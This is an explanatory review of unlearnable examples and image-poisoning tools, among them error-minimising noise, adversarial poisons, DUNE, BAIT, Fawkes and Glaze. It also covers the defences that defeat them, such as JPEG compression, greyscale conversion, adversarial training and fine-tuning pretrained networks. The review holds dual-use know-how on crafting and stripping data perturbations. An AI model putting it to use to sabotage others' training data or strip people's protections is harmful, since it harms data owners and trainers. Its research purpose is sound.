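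Separability also does not predict which methods are stronger. Zhu and colleagues compared nine methods using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between how well a linear classifier fitted the noise and how much accuracy ResNet-18 lost was 0.03. It was 0.28 when they fitted the classifier to the altered images instead. Because all nine methods work well, these low correlations do not show that separability is irrelevant, only that something else decides which method works best.

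Zhu and colleagues also object that if the noise were just a linear shortcut, it should badly hurt linear models. They trained linear models on CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of noise, and the models classified between 32.09% and 36.60% of clean images correctly, compared with 39.13% after training on clean images. ResNet-18 lost at least 70 percentage points of accuracy on the same data.

This objection is weaker than it looks. The classifiers that fitted the noise so well were trained without random crops and flips, which Zhu and colleagues describe as standard when they train networks to measure the damage. The linear models were probably trained with crops and flips too, in which case they may not have been able to use the pattern at all. Even a linear model that does use a shortcut can keep some of the natural signal, as the simulated classifier did.

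A more direct test is to remove the linear pattern and check whether learning recovers. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* proposes doing this with orthogonal projection. According to *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), the trainer first fits a linear classifier to the altered images, then subtracts from every image the part along the classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10 this removes at most ten of the 3,072 directions in which an image can vary.

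If linear separability were the cause, projection should recover the most accuracy on the most separable noise. Zhu and colleagues found that projection raised accuracy from 24.17% to 71.70% on images with error-minimising noise, but only from 9.95% to 19.29% on images with their own noise, although a linear classifier had fitted 99.91% of those images. Accuracy on images with autoregressive noise, which is not linearly separable, rose from 17.41% to 84.69%. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* reports that projection is less effective against autoregressive noise, so the sources disagree about this case. One possible reason for the poor recovery on Zhu and colleagues' noise is that its pattern is spread over many more than ten directions, so enough of it survives the projection.

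### Useful features in networks that fail

The simulated classifier did badly on clean images even though it gave the natural signal the correct sign. Real networks may do something similar. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports that networks trained on unlearnable images learn useful features, and that reweighting these features can produce high accuracy on clean images. The reweighting fits a new last layer on clean images and keeps the other layers of the trained network unchanged. In the simulation, this would change the weights from 2 and 10 to 1 and 0, which restores the full 97.7% accuracy.

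This counts against the idea that the network learns only the shortcut, and even more against the idea that there is nothing to learn. It does not show that the noise has no effect, because the reweighting needs clean, labelled images, which the owner hopes the trainer does not have. Training a new last layer on an untrained network also gives some accuracy, so only the accuracy above that baseline comes from the unlearnable images.

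Huang and colleagues also saw a network learn useful features before the noise took effect. They made the CIFAR-10 ship images unlearnable and added them as an extra class to CIFAR-100. Early in training, the network recognised 60% of clean ship images, but by the end it had lost this ability. They suspect that ships share features with some CIFAR-100 classes, so the network could have learned those features from the unaltered images.

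Their face experiments show how little useful learning may remain when every training image has the noise. They trained a network on a fully altered face collection and used its internal outputs to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that the network's outputs are more similar for a matching pair than for a non-matching pair, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. Guessing would score 0.5. They did not refit anything on clean faces, though, so the test could not detect useful features masked by the shortcut.

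Error-minimising noise does much less harm when the training method doesn't use labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on images with this noise using SimCLR, a contrastive method. It reached 89.54% accuracy on clean images, against 91.71% when trained on clean images. The content of the pictures is evidently still there. A network trained on labels fails because the label is easier to predict from the noise than from the content.

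### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose that all effective noise reduces the mutual information between clean and altered images, as the network represents them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another:

$$I(Z;Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

Here p(z, z′) is the probability density of the two values occurring together, and p(z) and p(z′) are their separate densities. If the two are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. For two normally distributed quantities, the mutual information is 0.14 if their correlation is 0.5 and 0.83 if it is 0.9. Z is the list of features the trained network computes for a clean image, and Z′ is the list it computes for the altered version.

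On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the estimated mutual information was 0.7122 for clean data and 0.6747 for images with random noise, which hardly harms training. For methods that do harm training, it ranged from 0.6400 for error-minimising noise to 0.4969 for the method that Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. The rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the loss of accuracy was 0.7818. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with 0.03 and 0.28 for linear separability.

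The comparison is slightly uneven because the ten cases behind the 0.7818 include random noise, which the separability figures leave out. Without random noise, the correlation is 0.70. Without the paper's own method as well, which was designed to have low mutual information, it is 0.57. That could easily arise by chance with only the eight earlier methods left. Among those eight, autoregressive noise has the largest drop in mutual information but only the fifth-largest loss of accuracy.

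Mutual information between long lists of features is hard to measure, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the lists. Zhu and colleagues therefore use sliced mutual information instead. They reduce each list to a single number by taking a random weighted sum, estimate the mutual information between the two numbers, and average over 2,000 random choices of weights. They tried four estimators, which gave different values but similar trends. All four start with the same slicing, so their agreement doesn't show whether sliced mutual information follows the same trends as mutual information itself.

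One of the paper's theorems bounds clean error above by the error on altered images, minus four times the mutual information, plus terms for the labels and for the difference between the two sets of features. The proof assumes that the clean features of each class follow a normal distribution, and that the altered features equal the clean ones plus independent normal noise. Even if these assumptions hold, reducing the mutual information raises only the upper limit on clean error, not necessarily the error itself. That limit may also be too high to matter. With ten equally common classes, the label term is 4 × ln 10, or about 9.2. Using the sliced estimate of 0.71 for clean data gives a limit above 6 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. This is only a rough check, because the sliced estimate is not the quantity in the theorem.

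Another theorem shows that mutual information is low if the altered features of each class are nearly normally distributed and lie close together. This is why the method pushes the features of a class together.

The simulated images show that accuracy can collapse without any loss of mutual information. In both versions, the owner adds the same pattern to every image of a class, so within a class each altered value is the clean value plus a constant, and either value can be calculated exactly from the other. No mutual information is lost by the measure Zhu and colleagues use, which estimates it within each class and averages the results. Clean accuracy still falls to 65% or 2.3%, depending on the version. This does not contradict their measurements, because deep networks respond to noise in more complicated ways.

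Zhu and colleagues' own results include a case where a similar drop in mutual information barely reduces accuracy. Under ordinary training, error-minimising noise lowers mutual information by 0.0722 and accuracy by 70.28 points. Under adversarial training at 8/255, it lowers mutual information by 0.0731 but accuracy by only 0.53 points. They compare these drops with those from random noise, which also lowers mutual information more under adversarial training (0.0524) than under ordinary training (0.0375). This makes the difference between the two kinds of noise smaller under adversarial training, but error-minimising noise still lowers mutual information more than random noise does, with almost no loss of accuracy.

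The best evidence that mutual information plays a causal role is an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues deliberately changed it. When they added a penalty on mutual information to the procedure for making error-minimising noise, the trained network's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. With adversarial poisons, it fell from 11.21% to 10.01%. But the penalty may change the noise in other ways. Noise that gives all the altered images of a class nearly the same features is also a cleaner shortcut, and a linear classifier fits 99.89% of the noise from their own method. The shortcut explanation therefore predicts the same result. Separating the two explanations would require noise that lowers mutual information without predicting the label. Random noise comes closest. It lowers mutual information about half as much as error-minimising noise does, and it lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by only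 0.34 points.

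## When unlearnable images are learned after all

The experiments in which error-minimising noise and adversarial poisons work so well share a set-up. The owner alters every training image, and the trainer takes a network with random starting parameters and trains it on the altered files as they are. The case for using such noise outside the laboratory depends on similar conditions:

1. The owner alters enough of the images from which a trainer could learn.
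2. The trainer trains a new network on these images and their labels by the ordinary method.
3. The noise survives whatever the trainer does to the files beforehand.
4. Therefore the trainer's model does badly on clean images.

Trainers often break these conditions without meaning to. They mix images from many sources, start from pretrained networks, and compress files to save space. A trainer who suspects added noise can also break the conditions on purpose.

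### Mixtures of clean and altered images

Huang and colleagues added per-image noise to a random share of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a ResNet-18 on the full set. For comparison, they trained the same network on only the clean images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Share of training images with noise | Trained on the mixture | Trained on the clean part only |
|---|---|---|
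| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

Accuracy collapses only when nearly all the training images carry the noise. With 40,000 of the 50,000 images altered, the network still reaches 86.85% accuracy, because 10,000 clean images are enough to learn most of the task. Later methods have the same weakness. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that with 90% of the images altered, networks reached 70.37% on error-minimising noise, 74.86% on its robust variant and 80.40% on adversarial poisons.

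The gap between the two columns measures what the altered images contribute. When 80% of the images are altered, the gap is 2.55 points. Those 40,000 images would have added 10.65 points if they had been clean, so the noise removed about three quarters of their contribution. Huang and colleagues conclude that the altered images remain unlearnable and that the clean ones account for the good result. In a mixture, protection therefore limits how much the owner's images contribute, but it doesn't stop the model from working.

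Fowl and colleagues ran the same comparison with adversarial poisons and say that adding poisoned images does not significantly improve on training with the clean images alone. Their results support this when clean images are plentiful, but not when they are scarce. With half of CIFAR-10 clean, the mixture gave 92.20% accuracy and the clean half alone gave 92.48%. With only a tenth clean, the mixture gave 85.34% and the clean tenth alone gave 82.30%. On ImageNet, also with a tenth clean, the figures were 47.81% and 45.18%.

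This outcome mostly satisfies a photographer who objects to her pictures improving someone's model. It does little for a company that hopes to stop a competitor from building a working classifier if the competitor has even a tenth of the data without the noise, either from before it was added or from another source.

An owner who controls every picture of one class is better protected. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified most clean birds (nearly all of them with per-class noise), while accuracy on the other nine classes barely fell. For a person, the class is every photograph of them that the trainer has, including those posted by friends and employers, and any left unaltered are the clean part of the mixture. None of these experiments varied the clean share within a single class, but nothing in the table suggests that a person could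 leave many photographs unaltered and still be protected.

Altering every picture of oneself also fails against a system that compares faces instead of naming them. Such a system turns each photograph into a list of features and checks whether two lists are close, so it does not have to learn any particular person. When only 50 people in the face collection had error-minimising noise on their photographs, the trained network could rarely name them, but it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person, because the other people's photographs had trained it to tell faces apart. Huang and colleagues note that about 2,600 people are enough to train a good feature extractor, and only noise on the whole collection stopped this kind of recognition.

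### Adversarial training and its price

In adversarial training, the trainer chooses the limit on the perturbations, called the training radius, whereas the owner chooses the budget for the noise.

If the radius is at least as large as the budget, the perturbations available to the trainer include one that subtracts the owner's noise exactly and restores the clean picture. The worst-case loss on the altered picture is therefore at least the loss on the clean one, so a network that reaches a low worst-case loss in training must also do well on the originals. In practice the trainer uses PGD, which only approximates the worst case, and the network may not reach a low loss. Still, when Fowl and colleagues applied adversarial training to images with class-targeted poisons at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from about 7% to 83.01%.

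Fu, He and colleagues (2022) tested smaller radii in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a noise budget of 8/255. The last column shows results for their own noise, which they designed to withstand a radius of 4/255.

| Training radius | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisons | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 27.09% |
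| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 48.16% |

Adversarial poisons stop working when adversarial training uses a radius of 1/255, which is far too small to recover the clean images. Recovering them therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, which make up most of the patterns in adversarial poisons. Error-minimising noise keeps working until the radius reaches about 2/255, perhaps because planted patterns are stronger than natural ones and take a larger change to reverse.

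Early papers stressed the drawbacks of adversarial training. Fowl and colleagues call it a poor solution because it needs extra computation and greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet. The loss of accuracy depends on the radius, though. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, Fu and colleagues measured 80.66% accuracy with ordinary training on clean images. With a radius of 1/255, networks trained on images with error-minimising noise reached 74.88%, and those trained on adversarial poisons reached 75.14%. A trainer who knows to use a small radius loses about six points. At 4/255, networks reached only 66.62% even when trained on clean images.

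Robust error-minimising noise is the reply. It keeps the loss low even after the trainer has perturbed the image again:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i^u\|_\infty \le \rho_u}\; \max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty \le \rho_a} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i^u+\delta_i^a, y_i)$$

Here δᵘ is the owner's noise with budget ρᵤ, and δᵃ is the simulated trainer's perturbation with radius ρₐ. By the same subtraction argument, if ρᵤ is no larger than ρₐ, the inner maximum is at least the loss on the clean image, so the noise suppresses nothing. The owner therefore needs a budget larger than the trainer's radius, but the owner's noise must stay imperceptible to viewers, while the trainer's radius is limited only by the accuracy lost as it grows.

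The noise also has to still work after random cropping and flipping. Fu and colleagues therefore average the loss over several random versions of each image when computing the noise. This step lowered the accuracy of a network trained with a radius of 4/255 from 89.41%, nearly the 89.51% for clean images, to 48.16%.

The robust noise barely affected DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% at a radius of 4/255, against 83.27% with clean images. It also failed at that radius when Fu and colleagues trained on a CIFAR-10 set in which only 80% of the images had the noise. Accuracy was 88.09%, compared with 79.41% from training on the clean 20% alone and 48.16% when every image had noise. A few clean images seem to let the network use most of the content in the altered ones. At a radius of 2/255 the noise still worked, and the mixture gave 82.98%, against 83.37% for the clean part alone.

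### Greyscale, compression and purification

The first tests of processing favoured the owner. Fowl and colleagues tried smoothing the images, adding random noise and three common ways of mixing or cutting out parts of pictures, and none raised accuracy above 16%. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of augmentation, and the best reached 58.51%. Later researchers found much better tools:

- **Greyscale conversion** replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one weighted average. A pattern that raises red and lowers blue can cancel out.
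- **JPEG compression** splits a picture into small blocks, describes each as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and rounds off the fine ones. Noise that changes from pixel to pixel is mostly fine waves.
- **Adversarial augmentation** applies strong random combinations of transformations to each image and favours those that raise the loss.
- **Diffusion purification** adds random noise to the picture and then has a diffusion model remove it, along with the perturbation. The trainer needs a diffusion model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like.

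Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tested twelve earlier kinds of noise against seven defences, including these four. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and repeated each run three times. The table shows six of the twelve and DUNE, the method the paper introduces.

| Noise | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial augmentation | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion purification |
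|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.26% | 69.72% | 82.08% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 82.07% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.81% | 59.12% | 43.34% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 82.05% |
| Stable error-minimising | 15.94% | 32.43% | 39.29% | 31.94% | 81.58% | 85.82% |
| Adversarial poison | 31.41% | 82.81% | 66.46% | 20.99% | 81.32% | 86.33% |
| Autoregressive | 11.68% | 83.80% | 45.83% | 38.87% | 81.33% | 87.16% |
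| Class-specific blur | 25.48% | 49.32% | 40.78% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 34.18% |
| DUNE | 13.26% | 24.96% | 19.55% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 57.49% |

JPEG compression alone brought accuracy to between 78% and 82% for eleven of the twelve older methods. Greyscale is less dependable. It nearly restores full accuracy on error-minimising noise but has almost no effect on adversarial poisons, presumably because they contain patterns that remain visible in black and white.

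The trainer can try several defences and keep the one that works best. For eleven of the twelve older methods, at least one of the seven defences brought accuracy above 82%. The exception was class-specific blur, where the best result was 72.02%, from a defence designed against that kind of blur. To find the best defence, the trainer needs some clean labelled pictures to test on, but far fewer than it takes to train a model. Even with the best defence, accuracy stays below the 94% to 95% that ResNet-18 reaches on clean CIFAR-10.

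The same tests are relevant to the disagreement over whether orthogonal projection defeats autoregressive noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 29.45%, while Zhu and colleagues reported 84.69%, so at least one of the results depends on details of the set-up.

### DUNE

DUNE puts two shortcuts into each image so that no single defence removes both. The first is an ordinary perturbation within 8/255, made with thirty steps of PGD that push the image towards the class three places later in the list, much as in class-targeted poisoning. The gradients are averaged over five saved versions of the surrogate. The second is a slight colour cast, made by adding the same three numbers to the red, green and blue values of every image in a class. A gradient-free search chooses the numbers so that the network again leans towards the wrong class.

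The PGD perturbation and the colour cast fail against different defences. With only the perturbation, accuracy was 80.66% after JPEG compression and 18.68% after greyscale conversion. With only the colour cast, it was 47.25% after JPEG and 70.93% after greyscale. JPEG keeps a block's average colour almost exactly, so it leaves a uniform cast almost unchanged. With both parts and all five saved models, accuracy was 31.18% after JPEG and 11.85% after greyscale.

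The comparison with older methods is not quite even, because DUNE applies the 8/255 budget only to the PGD part of its perturbation. It limits the colour cast with image-quality measures (PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS) instead, so the total change to a pixel can exceed the usual budget. Some of DUNE's advantage may come from changing the images more.

Processing aimed at both parts of DUNE's perturbation recovers much of the accuracy. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues normalised each image's colour channels separately, which removes a uniform cast, and then applied JPEG compression, ResNet-18 reached 67.97%. A similar step in another colour space gave 56.69%. Under the same treatment, accuracy on the older methods was between 79% and 82%, so DUNE is clearly stronger, but a trainer who has read the paper can still get a usable, if mediocre, classifier. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, DUNE did little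 better than plain error-minimising noise against adversarial augmentation, with accuracy of 49.22% compared with 53.40%.

Meerza and colleagues escape these defences in another way, by editing tone, lighting or expression, because these edits contain no fine pattern for compression or smoothing to remove. They report a better balance between picture quality and protection than pixel noise offers.

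### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

The expected trainer starts from random parameters, but many real trainers download a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the noise still works on these networks by fine-tuning all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered with a budget of 8/255.

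| Training images | From random parameters | From ImageNet-pretrained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable noise | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Linearly separable random noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Transferable noise was among the strongest methods against a network trained from scratch, but it lowered the accuracy of a pretrained one by less than 1.5 percentage points. Game-theoretic noise seems to remain effective, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy. Several figures in the middle column match those in the original papers to two decimal places, so Li, Xu and colleagues probably copied them. That hardly matters here, because other groups have found the same near-chance results.

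A pretrained network already has features that separate frogs from trucks, so the noise is no longer much easier to learn than the content. To check this, Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones a few at a time, and accuracy on the altered images fell with each step. They also found that when they trained on images with error-minimising noise, the parameters of a network trained from scratch barely moved, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as on clean images.

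The layers nearest the pixels seem to matter most. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze some of the four blocks of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on CIFAR-10 with various kinds of noise. Accuracy on autoregressive noise was 79.27% with the first two blocks frozen, but 12.41% with the last two frozen. For error-minimising noise, the figures were 64.93% and 43.15%, compared with 18.47% for what the paper describes as training from scratch. They argue that the early layers have learned to respond to edges and textures of real objects, and pass on little of a pattern that resembles neither. If that is right, a trainer who freezes the early layers to save computation also filters out the noise, perhaps without knowing it was there.

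Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate does not help much by itself. Li, Xu and colleagues rebuilt three older methods this way, and the fine-tuned network still reached 59.84% accuracy on error-minimising noise, 56.08% on its robust variant and 82.65% on transferable noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that noise made for one set of pretrained parameters is less effective against another. A data owner seldom knows which network a trainer will download.

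BAIT, the countermeasure of Li, Xu and colleagues, changes what the noise has to do. Error-minimising noise helps the network give a picture its correct label, and a pretrained network can do that from the content. BAIT looks for patterns that decide the label even when the content points elsewhere:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta^*, x^i+\delta^j, y^j)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x^i+\delta^i, y^i)\right], \quad i \ne j$$

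The superscripts stand for classes, and each class has its own pattern δ. The right-hand part simulates a trainer, who sees frogs with the frog pattern under the label "frog". The left-hand part puts the truck pattern on a frog picture and adjusts the pattern until the network answers "truck". Solving both parts exactly would take too long, so the procedure alternates between them:

1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and take one training step on images that carry their own class's pattern.
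2. Put another class's pattern on each image and adjust that pattern so that the updated copy gives the pattern's class.
3. Update the surrogate itself on the images with the new patterns, and repeat.

The procedure starts with wrong classes that the network easily confuses with the true one, moves on to random classes, and ends with the least likely ones. A pattern that makes the network classify a frog as a truck has to be a stronger signal than the frog itself. The owner then adds each class's pattern to that class's own pictures and releases them with correct labels. The fine-tuned network reached 23.68% accuracy with the easy stage alone and 14.40% with all three stages.

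BAIT relies on some assumptions that an owner may not be able to meet. All images of a class share one pattern, so averaging them exposes it. The owner also has to guess which classes the trainer will use. If every dog carries the same pattern, the pattern is useless as a shortcut for telling breeds apart. The surrogate has to resemble the trainer's network as well, although this seems to be the smallest difficulty. Patterns made on an ImageNet surrogate also held accuracy to 20.58% on a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and to 9.75% on one pretrained on house numbers.

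BAIT's results are weaker on harder datasets. The fine-tuned network reached 24.91% accuracy on 102 kinds of flower and 24.22% on 100 ImageNet classes. This is lower than the 38% to 59% it reached with older methods, but well above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression left accuracy below 21% until the compression became severe. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose to 68.08%, though even clean images gave only 73.95% at that setting.

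The trainer in these experiments may also be weak. The pretrained network reached 84.10% on unaltered CIFAR-10, about ten points less than a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Wang, Ni and colleagues got between 90% and 95% on unaltered images with pretrained blocks. It is unclear whether BAIT holds against fine-tuning that makes better use of the pretrained features.

### What a guarantee can cover

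All this evidence comes from testing particular defences, and noise that withstands them may still fail against another. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025, instead seeks a mathematical upper bound on accuracy. Its certificate covers every classifier whose parameters lie within some distance η of a surrogate that the owner has trained on the altered images.

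Nobody can test all these classifiers one by one, so the method adds random noise to the surrogate's parameters many times and measures the accuracy each time. If the noise is normally distributed, the results near the surrogate also constrain the results a little further away. Certificates of this type usually rest on the following fact. Suppose an outcome has probability p under normal noise with standard deviation σ. If the centre of the noise moves by a distance η, the probability is still at least

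$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, suppose 98.9% of the noisy copies of the surrogate score below 60%. For any centre within one standard deviation of the surrogate, at least 90% of the noisy copies then score below 60% too.

In the paper's text example, the surrogate was a small language classifier, and the training data were film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The surrogate scored 52%, about the same as guessing. At a distance of 1, the certified limit on accuracy was 61% for at least 90% of the noisy classifiers. Within that distance, the limit holds however the trainer arrived at the parameters.

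The difficulty is that a distance of 1 covers very little. If the distance is Euclidean, changing each parameter of a ten-million-parameter network by about 0.0003 uses it up. A trainer who uses adversarial training, compresses the images first or starts from a pretrained network will probably end up much further away, where the certificate does not apply. More smoothing noise widens the certified region, but the paper warns that it also loosens the bound, because very noisy parameters give less information about the classifiers of interest. Wang, Ni and colleagues describe the certificates as upper bounds on achievable test accuracy, but this is true only near the surrogate.

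### Published photographs and later models

The argument for protection also leaves out time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, make this their central objection to face cloaks, perturbations that people add to photographs of themselves before posting them. A recognition system that trains on the cloaked photographs should then fail to recognise the person in new, unaltered ones. They examined two such tools, Fawkes, which people had downloaded more than 500,000 times, and LowKey. Their reasoning runs as follows:

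1. Scrapers copy a photograph when its owner publishes it, and the owner cannot change the copy.
2. The trainer can use the copy at any later time, with any method known by then.
3. The perturbation therefore has to fool every future model, including models whose makers have studied it.
4. Nobody can design a perturbation against methods that do not exist yet.
5. So the owner cannot rely on the protection to last.

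Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe an "oblivious" trainer, who does not know about the cloaks but keeps the photographs and waits for general progress in computer vision to make the cloaks useless. They also reject the comparison with an arms race, because a new cloak cannot protect photographs that scrapers have already collected, whereas a new defence against cloaking works on all of them.

The history of unlearnable examples fits this argument. Error-minimising noise and adversarial poisons date from 2021, and the greyscale and JPEG defences from 2023. Anyone who had kept CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise until then could have raised the accuracy of a model trained on them from about 18% to 89% by converting them to greyscale. Pretrained networks match the oblivious trainer even more closely, since people use them for reasons unrelated to noise.

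An owner could reply that a delay is still useful, because photographs lose value as people age and products change. But the delay has often been short. The paper by Huang and colleagues that introduced error-minimising noise also reported that adversarial training brought accuracy back to 79%, so a determined trainer would not have had to wait at all.

Another reply is that protection only needs to make an owner's pictures more trouble to use than they are worth, since someone who scrapes millions of images will not study the noise in a few hundred. This seems right for defences that need tailoring, such as the one against class-specific blur. It is less convincing for JPEG compression, which takes almost no effort and works on most kinds of noise, and for fine-tuning, which saves the trainer effort.

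The strongest reply applies to owners who publish continually and whose newest images matter most, such as news agencies. They can change the noise as defences appear, so a trainer who waits gets only old pictures. But once the old pictures are learnable, they become the clean part of a mixture, and experiments with mixtures suggest that a fairly small clean part is enough to train a working model. The newest images then add little to the model, but it still recognises whatever it learned from the old ones. Faces change slowly, so old photographs may be all that a recognition system needs to identify people who use Fawkes or LowKey.

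## Protecting artwork from image generators: Glaze and Nightshade

Face cloaks and unlearnable examples are used against recognition models, but many artists worry more about image generators, which can copy their style convincingly enough to compete with them for work. A research group at the University of Chicago has released two free tools for artists. Glaze adds a style cloak to a picture, so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade alters a picture so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong meaning of a word. By mid-2025 people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

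### How a generator encodes and learns a picture

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a short written description, called a prompt. Most of the work on Glaze and Nightshade used Stable Diffusion, an open model that anyone can download and modify. It has an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The encoder, written Φ, compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called its encoding. A 512 × 512 pixel colour picture takes 786,432 numbers, and its encoding takes 16,384. The denoiser works only on encodings, and the decoder turns an encoding back into a picture.

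In training, the computer encodes a captioned picture x and mixes random noise n into the encoding. It then adjusts the denoiser's parameters θ so that the denoiser can predict the noise from the mixture and the caption c:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| n - n_\theta(z_t, t, c)\right\|_2^2\right] \quad \text{where} \quad z_t = a_t\,\Phi(x) + b_t\, n$$

The number t sets how noisy the mixture is, through the fixed weights a and b. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, using the prompt to guide the predictions. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

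The original pixels enter this formula only through the encoding Φ(x). Glaze and Nightshade both depend on changing this encoding a lot while changing the picture very little, so that the denoiser learns something people do not see in the picture.

A general model can already imitate artists whose names appear in many of its training captions. To copy another artist's style, a person downloads about 20 of the artist's pictures, has a program caption them, adds the artist's name to each caption and continues training the model on the result. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this fine-tuning took an average of 18 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The model then produces new pictures in that style when a prompt contains the artist's name, which researchers call style mimicry. Artists have few legal remedies because copyright protects particular works, not styles. According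 to the LightShed project page, legal analysts made that point in 2025, when ChatGPT users produced large numbers of pictures that resembled Studio Ghibli films.

### How Glaze hides a style

Face cloaks do little to protect artwork from image generators. A face recogniser's features mainly describe who a person is, whereas a generator's encoder must keep enough information to rebuild the whole picture, including the objects, their positions and the colours. A cloak that pushes this encoding in an arbitrary direction mostly changes features unrelated to style. Shan and colleagues tested the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey on artworks, and both performed poorly even when the changes were plainly visible.

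Glaze therefore has to change the style part of the encoding and leave the rest alone. Nobody has a formula for style, so the tool works from an example:

1. It picks a target style T that differs moderately from the artist's own, choosing at random among styles whose average encodings lie neither very close nor extremely far away.
2. An image generator redraws the artist's picture in the target style and keeps the subject and layout. This gives the redrawn picture Ω(x, T).
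3. The program searches for a small change δ that brings the encoding of the original close to the encoding of the redrawn picture.

The search minimises

$$\left\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta)\right\|_2^2 + \alpha\cdot\max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x) - p,\; 0\right)$$

Both pictures show the same scene, so their encodings differ mostly in style, and the cloak mainly changes the encoded style. The α term penalizes visible changes, but only when the LPIPS distance between the cloaked picture and the original exceeds the budget p. With p = 0.05, a cloak at a distance of 0.04 has no penalty, and one at 0.07 has a penalty of 0.02 × α. The budget p applies to the LPIPS distance, whereas ε limits the change to each pixel value, so a single value can move by more than 8/255 as long as the LPIPS distance stays low.

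The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait. After Glaze alters the portrait, a person may see no change, but a model encodes it as something closer to an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock. A generator fine-tuned on many such portraits then links the portrait artist's name with the wrong style.

Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift in features is enough to protect an artist. A small shift often leaves a classifier's output unchanged, because the classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A generator's output varies continuously, so a small shift produces a blend of two styles, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes. That blend is of little use to someone who wants to sell imitations of the artist's style.

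### What artists thought of the cloaks

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze mostly by surveying artists. The first survey had 1,156 participants from the art community, and 151 of them took part in a longer follow-up.

The researchers showed each participating artist three pairs of original and cloaked pictures and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. At a budget of 0.03, 94.3% were willing or very willing, and at 0.05 more than 92% were. At 0.2, where the cloak is clearly visible, 32.8% said yes.

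These answers measure what artists will tolerate rather than what they can see. Several participants said they would accept some damage because they feared losing their style, and over 80% already posted their work with watermarks or at low resolution. The photographers and artists who rated noisy portraits for Meerza and colleagues were much less tolerant, but they were getting no protection in return. The Glaze team says its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, as one would expect if texture masks noise.

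For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned generators on the work of 4 living artists, who had supplied private pictures, and 9 historical artists. Participants saw four real pictures by an artist next to four imitations and rated how successful the protection was on a five-point scale. The table gives the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful". All rows after the first use a budget of 0.05.

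| Condition | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% |
| Cloak, imitator uses the same encoder as Glaze | 93.3% |
| Cloak, imitator uses a different encoder | Over 90.2% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures cloaked | 87.2% |
| Imitator adds noise or compression, then repairs the generated pictures | Over 85.3% |
| Imitator first trains the model to resist cloaks | Over 88.7% |

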